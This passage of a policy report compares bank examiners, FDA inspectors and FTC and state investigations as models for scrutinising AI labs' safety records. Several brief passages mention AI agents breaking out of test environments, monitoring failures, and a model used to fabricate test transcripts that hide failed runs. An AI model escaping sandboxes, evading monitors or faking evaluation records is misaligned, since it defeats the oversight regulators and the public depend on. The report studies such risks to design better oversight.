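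In October 2025, the Fed told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on processes and documentation. It also told them that if a bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating, they should generally accept the auditors' word that the bank has fixed a problem. The Fed planned to shrink its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. The same month, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit "matters requiring attention" mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and to violations of banking law. Examiners could still make other suggestions, but a bank would be free to ignore them.

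All three agencies also stopped examining banks for "reputation risk" in 2025. Supporters of the change say officials had used this vague idea to push banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers, including cryptocurrency firms. A supervisor with access to everything and few written limits can abuse its position, and the same worry would apply to officials stationed inside an AI lab.

Barr, who stayed on as a Fed governor, has been the most prominent critic of the new approach. He warned in November 2025 that it could leave examiners unable to act until a bank was already in trouble. Weak management usually comes before heavy losses, so examiners who must wait for signs of financial harm may act too late. Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank. Bowman's supporters note that examiners issued many findings but none on the biggest danger until late 2022. Barr's supporters can answer that the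 findings on management were correct and that the examiners' mistake was enforcing them too slowly.

Stress tests have caused a related argument. Each year the Fed tests large banks against a new hypothetical recession and uses the results to set their capital requirements. Banking groups sued in December 2024 over the secrecy of its models. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on each year's scenario in advance. It seems fair for a company to know the formula that determines its costs. Barr objected that banks would arrange their business to suit the test, and some evidence supports him. Passalacqua and colleagues cite research showing that banks moved into safer investments before a stress test they expected and moved back afterward.

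Bowman's approach would be harder to defend for AI labs than for banks. Examiners who pay less attention to a bank's procedures can still watch its capital, cash and losses. An AI regulator has no comparable figures that would warn it of a catastrophe, so much of what it can examine is the lab's procedures and the records of whether staff followed them.

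## How do drug inspectors test a manufacturer's records?

Drug inspectors also depend heavily on procedures and records. Testing a tablet destroys it, so a factory tests a few from each batch and keeps records of how it made the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends inspectors to check whether the records are true. Its rules on good manufacturing practice cover everything from cleaning equipment to storing test results. If a factory breaks these rules, federal law treats its drugs as adulterated, even if the drugs themselves have no defects.

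### From the front gate to an import ban

About 4,700 plants were subject to FDA inspection in January 2024, 58% of them abroad, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The FDA made 1,065 inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, so it has to choose which plants to visit. A computer model ranks them by factors such as their products, their record and the time since the last visit, according to GAO's *Foreign Drug Inspections*. Inspection becomes mandatory for any plant that has gone five years without a routine one. Inspectors also visit some plants before the FDA approves a new drug, and others after a complaint or a tip.

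Inspectors don't need to suspect a violation before they inspect a plant, but they must show their credentials and give the person in charge a written notice when they arrive. At a plant that makes prescription drugs, they can look at the equipment, processes and records that bear on whether the drugs are adulterated. The law doesn't let them inspect financial data, pricing data or most personnel files. A similar limit might make the job harder for inspectors at an AI lab, since the lab's spending on tests is a clue to how much effort it put into them.

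Before leaving, the inspectors fill out a Form 483 listing the problems they saw and discuss it with the managers. If the company replies within 15 business days, the FDA normally considers the reply before deciding whether to send a warning letter. In a convincing reply, the company explains what caused each problem, shows that it checked whether other batches had the same problem, and includes evidence that it fixed the problem.

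Officials then classify the inspection. "No action indicated" means they found little or nothing wrong, and "voluntary action indicated" leaves the company to correct the problems itself. The worst outcome, "official action indicated", means the problems are serious enough for the FDA to act. It may send a warning letter, which it publishes, or issue an import alert, which lets officials hold a plant's drugs at the border without testing them. According to Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025*, warning letters about drugs rose from 167 in fiscal year 2024 to 249 in fiscal year 2025, although the number of drug inspections hardly changed.

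An import alert can cost a manufacturer far more than a fine. After inspectors found deception at a plant run by the Indian company Wockhardt in 2013, the FDA banned imports from the plant. The ban threatened about $100 million in sales, a hundred times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

Since 2012, a drug has counted as adulterated if the owner or operator of the plant that makes it delays, limits or refuses an inspection. FDA guidance gives the example of a company that leaves an inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the documents or people the inspector asked for. Without this rule, the FDA would have to prove that something was wrong with drugs the company had stopped it from checking. The rule is especially useful abroad, where American officials can't force their way into a factory but can stop its products at the border. An equivalent rule for AI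 would make it illegal to sell a model while its developer was obstructing an inspection.

The FDA can also demand records before a visit or instead of one. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reports that the agency sent warning letters to two Chinese ingredient makers that refused.

### Looking for the test that failed

Suppose a tablet must contain between 90% and 110% of the dose on the label. A technician dissolves a sample and runs it through an instrument that measures the drug. The first run gives 86% and the second 88%. The technician adjusts the settings, gets 92% on the third run and writes that on the certificate.

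An inspector works backwards from the certificate. The 92% on it should match an electronic file from the instrument, the file should match an entry in the instrument's log, and the log should match the notebook and the printout from the scales. If the log lists three runs and the company's file contains one, the inspector asks for the other two. FDA rules require laboratories to keep complete data from every test. A company that gets a failing result has to investigate it, and can't simply repeat the test until the batch passes.

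The most useful record is often the audit trail, the software's automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each file and when. Inspectors look for deleted files, unexplained gaps and reset clocks, and they check who can switch the log off. If six technicians share one administrator password, the log may show that someone deleted the 86% run but not who.

Peter Baker, an FDA inspector who worked in India from 2012, skipped the guided tours and went straight to the laboratory computers. He found that technicians were running hidden tests first and using the results to adjust the settings for the official tests. *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* (Katherine Eban, New York Times, 2019) reports that he found fraudulent or deceptive data at 29 of the 38 plants he inspected in India, and later at 38 of 48 in China. These figures don't give a rate for the whole industry,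 because they come from one determined inspector and the FDA may have sent him to plants it already distrusted. But they suggest that less curious inspectors had been missing a lot.

An audit trail covers only the machines it is connected to, and some plants kept hidden laboratories. At Wockhardt, Baker and another inspector stopped a worker who was sneaking a bag of records out of the plant. The records led Baker to vials of insulin containing metal fragments, which the plant had knowingly released in India and other foreign markets.

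Under rules like these, the lab that ran its virus test five times and reported only the 38% would have to keap all five results and explain the difference. Its evaluation software would need a log that testers couldn't edit. An AI lab could also use its own model to write hundreds of convincing test transcripts in an afternoon, which drug makers have had less reason to worry about. An inspector would therefore want copies or digital fingerprints that somebody outside the lab had stored when the tests were run.

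### The audits that inspectors agree not to read

Drug companies also audit themselves. Under a policy that dates from 1989, FDA inspectors on routine visits do not review or copy the reports of these internal quality audits. They may ask the company to certify in writing that it did the audits and made any necessary corrections.

The FDA wants audits to be candid, and auditors can write more plainly when they expect only colleagues to read their reports. An auditor who expects an inspector to read the report may write that cleaning procedures "could benefit from further review" instead of stating that nobody has cleaned the mixer since March.

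In exchange, the FDA gives up the quickest way to find out what the company already knows. An inspector may spend three days looking for a fault that an internal auditor described the month before. The certificate doesn't help much, because a dishonest company can sign it. Officials can still obtain audit reports in litigation, under a search warrant, and in some investigations of clinical trials. They can also read the underlying production records, including the company's investigation of a failed batch.

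Bank supervisors, by contrast, read internal audits but keep what they learn confidential. There is little evidence on which approach produces franker audits. The FDA seems less committed to its approach than it was, since its revised rules for medical devices, in force since February 2026, dropped a similar exemption.

The banking approach is probably better for AI labs. An inspector can understand a drug plant's raw data without the audit report by comparing the data with a specification. A regulator reading a lab's training logs might need the internal review to tell which logs matter.

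### What Ranbaxy made up

Ranbaxy, India's largest drug company, sold cheap generic drugs in the United States. In 2004, Ranbaxy assigned a manager, Dinesh Thakur, to check the test data behind its products after World Health Organization inspectors had found problems at one of the company's contractors. His team found missing and invented data for drugs that Ranbaxy sold in many countries. His boss presented the findings to directors, and both men later resigned. In August 2005, Thakur began writing to the FDA, at first under a false name.

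Ranbaxy's American subsidiary admitted to fraud, much of it involving stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength until its expiry date. A company might have to test samples after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy did some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, and gave the FDA false dates. It also refrigerated samples before testing them, which could make a drug seem to last longer than it would in a warm bathroom cabinet.

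The FDA had inspected Ranbaxy's plants and approved its drugs without uncovering this. False dates in a table of stability results look like real ones, so an inspector has to compare the table with the instrument logs, and needs a reason to pick that table out of thousands. Thakur's information gave inspectors that reason. Those who visited in 2006 found incomplete test records and an inadequate stability programme, but Ranbaxy still put false dates in annual reports it filed in 2006 and 2007.

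The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs in 2008. In May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first letter, the company pleaded guilty to seven felonies (Eban, 2019), but prosecutors charged no executives. The company paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties, and Thakur received about $48 million of that under a federal whistleblower law.

Thakur's internal review would have been the best evidence. The FDA's policy may not have covered it, because it wasn't a routine quality audit, but an inspector on an ordinary visit would have had little reason to know it existed.

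### Arriving a day early

American plants usually get no warning of an FDA inspection. For foreign plants, the FDA traditionally gave weeks or months of notice, partly because inspectors needed visas. The FDA also let companies arrange the inspectors' local travel, and some companies organised golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal for them.

The head of the FDA's India office, Altaf Lal, persuaded the agency to try short-notice and unannounced visits. The first was due on a Monday in January 2014, eight months after Ranbaxy's guilty plea, at one of the company's plants. The FDA feared a leak and sent its inspectors on the Sunday instead. They found dozens of workers backdating forms for training, cleaning and laboratory tests. A notebook on one desk listed the documents the workers still had to forge. At another company's plant, the records of sterility tests were in perfect order, but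 most of the samples didn't exist.

Eban calculated from FDA records that the rate of "official action indicated" classifications rose by almost 60% under the programme. The FDA ended it in July 2015 without explanation. According to records she obtained, officials also softened that classification for more than 100 Indian plants from 2013 to 2018, which let their drugs keep reaching American patients. Like the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, the FDA sometimes had the information but acted on it less than its inspectors might have expected. It was also under political pressure to approve more cheap drugs.

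A second trial began in 2022, in India and China. The FDA planned to compare about 250 unannounced inspections (72 hours' notice at most) with about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, described a working paper that uses data from the trial to compare Indian plants' results in surprise inspections with the same plants' results before the trial, when they had plenty of notice. The odds of the worst outcome rose by nearly 250% when inspections were a surprise. If a plant had a 10% chance of the worst outcome with notice, it would have about a 28% chance without it.

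Comparing each plant with itself rules out the explanation that the FDA chose worse plants for its surprise visits. But the surprise visits came later, and standards may have slipped while the pandemic kept inspectors away. GAO also notes that, for safety, the FDA sent two inspectors on each unannounced visit in the trial, where it had usually sent one, and two inspectors can find more problems than one. Some of the 250% difference may therefore have nothing to do with surprise, though the backdated forms leave little doubt that surprise matters.

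Not everyone agrees that surprise inspections matter much. ISHN's *Serious concerns raised over FDA’s capacity to inspect overseas drug makers* reports that Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's top drug official, told Congress that the advantage of unannounced visits was "just a hypothesis" and that announced ones had found many problems. EFPIA, which represents large drug companies in Europe, surveyed inspections from 2025 and found similar outcomes with and without notice. That may well be true of its members, but a well-run plant has nothing to fix before inspectors arrive, so surprise should make a difference mainly at badly run plants.

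In May 2025, the agency announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad (*FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025)). Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, an article by two FDA officials, give the results up to the summer of 2026:

| FDA office | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
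| India | 47% of 139 inspections unannounced | 87% of 76 inspections unannounced |
| China | 19% of 192 inspections unannounced | 61% of 114 inspections unannounced |

The share of the India office's inspections that were unannounced rose mostly because the office did fewer announced ones. The percentages work out to about 65 unannounced inspections in 2025 and 66 in the first ten months or so of 2026. In China, the number of unannounced inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70. Miller and Zeta do not report what the inspectors found.

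Staffing may be the main limit on inspections. In June 2024, four of the FDA's seven inspector posts in India were vacant, as were seven of its nine in China. Over the previous three years or so, the agency had hired 105 people into its main pool of drug inspectors and lost the same number. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than drug factories do.

### The third visit by the same inspector

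*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether an inspector who knows a plant well is better at finding its faults. It used seven years of data on medical device plants, covering 4,767 inspections, of which 1,570 were repeat visits by the same inspector. A later recall gives some indication of what an inspector missed.

Inspectors' verdicts predicted later recalls well on their first visit to a plant, but were much less reliable on repeat visits. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the recall rate was also 21% higher after a second visit by the same inspector and 57% higher after a third. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball said the findings suggest a risk of complacency.

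The FDA may send the same inspector back to plants it is worried about, which could explain the recalls. But that wouldn't easily explain why the verdicts stopped predicting recalls. The figure for third visits is less certain than the one for second visits, since only 285 of the inspections were third or later visits. Still, the result is some evidence against stationing permanent inspectors inside AI labs. A regulator might keep a permanent team for its knowledge of the lab and occasionally send an inspector new to the lab to check the team's conclusions.

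### The antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

A drug company has to show that it can make a drug properly and that the drug works. It could run ten clinical trials and publish only the best three. The FDA guards against this by learning about trials before anyone knows the results. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the agency its plan, including how it will measure success. When it applies for approval, it must submit data on individual patients from both failed and successful trials. FDA statisticians can use this data to redo the analysis.

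Companies comply partly because the FDA can refuse to let them sell the drug. *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, by the AI Now Institute, attributes much of the agency's power to this control over market access.

Doctors used to see much less trial data than the FDA did. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched medical journals for each trial.

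| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but a doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% were. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this gap came from companies not submitting bad results and how much from journals rejecting them. They could see the gap only because the FDA had a complete list of the trials.

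Since a 2007 law, companies have had to register most drug trials beyond the earliest stage on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry names the main outcome in advance. Results are generally due within a year of collecting the last data on that outcome, although a company can get more time if the FDA hasn't yet approved the drug. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, before inflation, but the FDA didn't send its first formal notice of a violation until 2021. (A lab could register an AI evaluation before running it in much the same way.)

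*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

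The study can't show how much of the drop from 57% to 8% was due to registration, because every registered trial was also a recent one and there were no unregistered trials from the same years for comparison. Registration may have stopped researchers from picking a flattering outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the later trials, some other heart-related measure did improve, so researchers could have picked that one. But ordinary heart care had also improved by then, which made it harder for a new treatment to beat, and earlier researchers may already have found the easy gains.

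### Side effects that nobody reports

Even a large, honest trial can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000. Once a drug is on sale, its maker must therefore report any serious, unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of hearing about it. SB 53 also gives AI labs 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. Under the drug rules, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, so a company can report a death before the cause is clear.

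The weakest part of drug safety reporting is outside the company, because doctors and patients in the United States don't have to report side effects and usually don't. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of all cases and about 85% of serious ones.

Companies also sometimes report late. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma et al., 2015) covers 1.6 million reports subject to the 15-day deadline. About 10% arrived late, and reports were more likely to be late if the patient had died. A death may take longer to investigate, but a company may also be more reluctant to report it.

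The FDA can't calculate how common a side effect is from reports alone, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without harm, but they can still be useful for comparing drugs. Ball told the Senate about a study that matched generic drugs made in India with equivalents made in the United States. The Indian drugs, particularly older ones, had over 50% more reports of serious side effects. This comparison works only if doctors are about equally likely to report problems with either kind, which seems plausible since few know where a tablet was made. The FDA also searches insurance claims and hospital records for signs of harm, so that it depends less on voluntary reports.

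Unlike a drug maker, an AI lab can monitor much of what its product does. But if a customer runs the model on private servers, or a user doesn't realise that the model caused harm, the lab may know no more about that harm than a drug maker knows about an unreported side effect.

### Would an AI lab have to open the door?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one. But the Court allowed agencies to get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they can show that they chose the business under a general, neutral plan, such as an inspection schedule based on accident rates.

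Closely regulated businesses get less protection from warrantless searches. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed police to inspect a junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant, and set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and surprise inspections must be necessary to serve that interest. The law must also make clear that owners should expect inspections, and limit when, where and what officials can search. Lower courts have treated drug manufacturers as closely regulated, so FDA inspectors can normally arrive at an American plant without a warrant.

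The Supreme Court has since kept the category of closely regulated industries small. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck this down because a hotel could not take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. It held that hotels did not qualify, although cities have long licensed them.

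An AI lab almost certainly wouldn't qualify today, because it needs no licence and state laws mostly require it to publish documents and report incidents. That could change if Congress passed a licensing law with regular inspections. In an earlier case about mines, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court said that newly regulated industries could count too, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry dangerous enough to need such inspections. A government lawyer would certainly quote that passage to defend inspections of AI labs. The lab's lawyers would quote *Patel* and reply that reading a training log is more like reading a guest register than walking through a mine.

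A regulator could make surprise visits without winning that argument, because a judge can issue an inspection warrant without telling the company first. If the agency only wanted records, it could send a subpoena, which the lab could challenge in court. But that would give the lab time to prepare, or to tamper with its records, unless the law also required it to preserve them from the moment the subpoena arrived.

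## How do consumer protection agencies compel companies to disclose?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, gets much of its evidence through subpoenas. It has no right to inspect an AI lab, and it has little more than a thousand employees to police unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy. It therefore tends to look closely at a company only after a complaint, a tip or a news story. Other agencies require companies to report dangerous products and car crashes.

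### Documents, answers and testimony

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the test for each. A company deceives consumers if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something important. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC must show a substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

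The FTC has applied the deception test to claims about training and evaluation. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, had advertised a system trained on millions of faces when the images came from only about 100,000 people. In April 2025 it alleged that Workado's tool for spotting AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate, was right only 53% of the time on general text. Neither company paid a fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking one, and the settlement also required outside audits.

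The FTC can investigate whether a company's claim is true by sending it a civil investigative demand, which must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. The company's lawyers then meet FTC staff, normally within two weeks, to negotiate which files to search and by when. A company that finds the demand too broad can petition the commission to narrow or cancel it, though the petition is public. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and the company is in contempt only if it then disobeys the judge's order.

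Someone at the company must swear that it has produced everything the demand covers, and the company must list any papers it withholds as privileged. The sworn statement would help with the missing virus tests, because if the FTC asked the invented lab for every run and the lab sent only the 38% one, someone there would have to swear falsely that it had sent them all.

The FTC can also question people under oath. An executive in a deposition has to answer each question as it comes, whereas a lawyer can spend a week polishing a written answer. An investigator who had found the invented lab's chat message about the 62% score could ask its recipient what happened next. Lying in reply is perjury, punishable by up to five years in prison.

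Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with chatbots that act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children. Each company gets similar questions, so officials can compare the answers, much as bank supervisors compare call reports.

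These studies are slow. The FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Two years into another study, of companies that manage prescription drug benefits, it reported that some had still not handed over everything. An AI lab might release a dozen models during a study that long.

### Arriving after the suspicion

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to demand information even "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The FTC could therefore question AI labs routinely. That is unlikely because it has a small staff and a very broad jurisdiction, and in practice it works very differently from a bank examiner.

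| | Bank examiner | FTC investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for looking | The calendar | Usually a suspicion |
| How long it lasts | Permanently, at the largest banks | Until the investigation closes |
| What the official can read | Almost any record | What the demand describes |
| Who searches the files | The examiner, with the bank's help | The company's own lawyers |
| What a reluctant company can do | Very little | Negotiate, object, then wait for a court order |
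| What the public learns | Usually nothing | The details of a lawsuit or settlement, if there is one |

The FTC's powers are better suited to reconstructing a known event than to discovering one. Once the FTC is suspicious, it can order a company to produce every email about a particular week and question the people who wrote them. But an FTC investigator would first need a reason to ask about the invented lab's five virus tests, while an examiner who visited the lab every quarter might come across them while reading about something else.

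### Fifty pages each for OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. The FTC has not explained what prompted the investigation.

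The FTC sent the demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. An FTC spokesperson confirmed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but their contents are known only from one unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The source said that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also expected the FTC to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

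Investigators who request marketing and incident records together can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. Brinsa suggests that words such as "sandboxed" or "monitored" in a sales presentation to a business customer could count as factual claims. Investigators could then check those claims against incident tickets.

Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. That day, Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors before a stock market listing. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, and that it expected a disproportionate share of the government's attention. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but declined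 to name them, so it is hard to tell whether the FTC singled out Anthropic.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's AI task force. According to Walker, Ferguson has accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals. A company that believes officials want to punish it may answer as narrowly as it can, or go to court. Techdirt reports that in May 2026 a federal court found that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. An AI lab that had criticised the government could try the same argument, but it would have to show that its opinions, rather than the break-ins, prompted the demand.

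Consumer protection law may also be poorly suited to some of the conduct. A lab that secretly runs a virus test on an unreleased model makes no claim to consumers by doing so, and speculative harm is not enough for an unfairness case. The FTC could probably still read the test records, because courts define relevance broadly in investigations, but it might have no case to bring.

The public might never learn what the records contained. The FTC sent OpenAI an earlier demand in 2023, about ChatGPT's false statements and data security, and it became public only because someone leaked it to the *Washington Post*. That inquiry appears to have had no public result.

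*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is also investigating METR. Brinsa describes a planned request for information, which does not imply that METR did anything wrong. An evaluator's files are an excellent check on what a lab says about itself. But a lab that expects the government to collect those files may give evaluators less access.

### Eight lawsuits in one day

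States have their own consumer protection laws. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of states. The Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* lists advertising, user retention, health data, AI models and internal policies among the subjects.

On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. Florida had sued in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "suppressing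 internal safety warnings". That suit also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he has a personal stake in the outcome.

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, plus another $10,000 where the victim was older or disabled, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). If a court counted each of 100,000 Arkansas users as one violation, the maximum would be $1 billion before the additional penalties. A court might count violations very differently, but penalties counted per customer can far exceed the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53.

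If the cases survive OpenAI's early objections, they will reach discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. A state could ask what OpenAI's researchers had found about suicidal users, who read the findings and why the company launched a feature anyway. Discovery covers only what is relevant to the claims, so a suit about teenagers and a chatbot would not normally reach tests for hacking or biological weapons. Arkansas may get further than most because it cites agents that broke out of their test environments and has asked for a ban on tests of OpenAI's most capable models until independent monitors have verified the safeguards. OpenAI will presumably argue that these tests have little to do with chatbot users in Arkansas.

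Lawsuits against Meta illustrate what discovery can produce. School districts suing the company revealed in a November 2025 court filing that its researchers had studied people who gave up Facebook for a week. The volunteers reported less depression and loneliness, and Meta ended the project. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Without the lawsuit, the public probably would not have learned about the findings.

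Discovery takes years, though, so a lawsuit is far too slow for a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release next month. Judges also often let companies keep documents under seal, and a settlement can end the search for evidence. Meta settled with nearly every state in August 2026 for $18 billion.

### A dehumidifier and a robotaxi

The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires companies that make, import or sell consumer products to report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. A company that isn't sure can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty applies even if no one has been hurt and the agency suspects nothing. For an AI lab, the equivalent trigger might be an alarming test result. The agency generally keeps the report confidential at first, and a report is not an admission that the product is defective.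 A company that reports and promptly starts a recall can also avoid an official finding that its product is hazardous.

Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, sold dehumidifiers in the United States that could overheat and catch fire. Two executives of its American company, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, learned of the danger in 2012. Prosecutors alleged that they withheld the information for at least six months while sales continued. Gree recalled about 2.5 million dehumidifiers in 2013. By 2016 it had received reports of about 450 fires and $19 million in property damage.

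The defect was bound to come out, because fires in people's homes are hard to hide. The criminal case depended on when the company had known about it. In 2021 Gree agreed to penalties of $91 million, and its American company pleaded guilty to failing to report. A jury convicted Chu and Loh in 2023, and in 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison. They were the first individuals tried for this offence, under a law that dates from 1972. An executive at another company would probably remember the prison sentences longer than the fine, even though the rarity of such trials makes the threat look remote.

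Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, filed a report about a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Cruise's first two written reports described the collision but left out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Employees had planned to play officials a video without explaining what it showed. In some meetings, a bad internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

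California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, about three weeks after the crash.

Cruise later admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The road-safety regulator fined it $1.5 million and another California agency fined it $112,500, for a total of about $2.1 million. Losing its regulators' trust and its permits plainly hurt Cruise more than the fines did, although the business had other problems. The chief executive resigned, the company dismissed other leaders and about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

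In both cases, officials had a source the company didn't control. Customers could see their dehumidifiers burning, and two agencies could compare what Cruise had told each of them. AI regulators could likewise compare the reports that a lab sends to California, New York and the EU. They could depend much less on customers when only employees use a model, since there may be no witnesses outside the company.

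### Claiming less

If a lab can be sued over its safety claims, its lawyers may advise it to make fewer. Research on shareholder lawsuits suggests that this happens. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 class actions over companies' disclosures and found that the companies told investors less afterwards. The companies' other troubles might explain that change, but *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that when some American states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors, companies there volunteered more forecasts.

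The law is meant to cause some of this silence. If a lab deletes the word "isolated" from its sales presentation because it can't prove that its agents are isolated, customers lose nothing of value. But useful information is lost if the lab also stops publishing accurate but awkward findings, such as the 132 monitoring failures that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.3-Codex. State laws that require publication limit how much a lab can withhold, though they don't stop it from being vague. Regulators can reduce the damage by bringing cases over unsupported boasts and not over frank admissions.

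Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies have started changing their policies and practices to prepare for possible investigations. The changes might make the chatbots safer or only make the companies' records look better, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

### The report that nobody writes

Fear of lawsuits can also affect what a company records for itself. After a cyberattack, a company normally hires specialists to find out how the attackers got in. If its lawyers hire the specialists to prepare for litigation, the company can claim the findings are privileged, but courts sometimes reject that claim. In 2020 a judge ordered Capital One, an American bank, to give customers' lawyers the report on a large data breach. The judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same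 report for ordinary business reasons, and noted that about 50 employees had received it.

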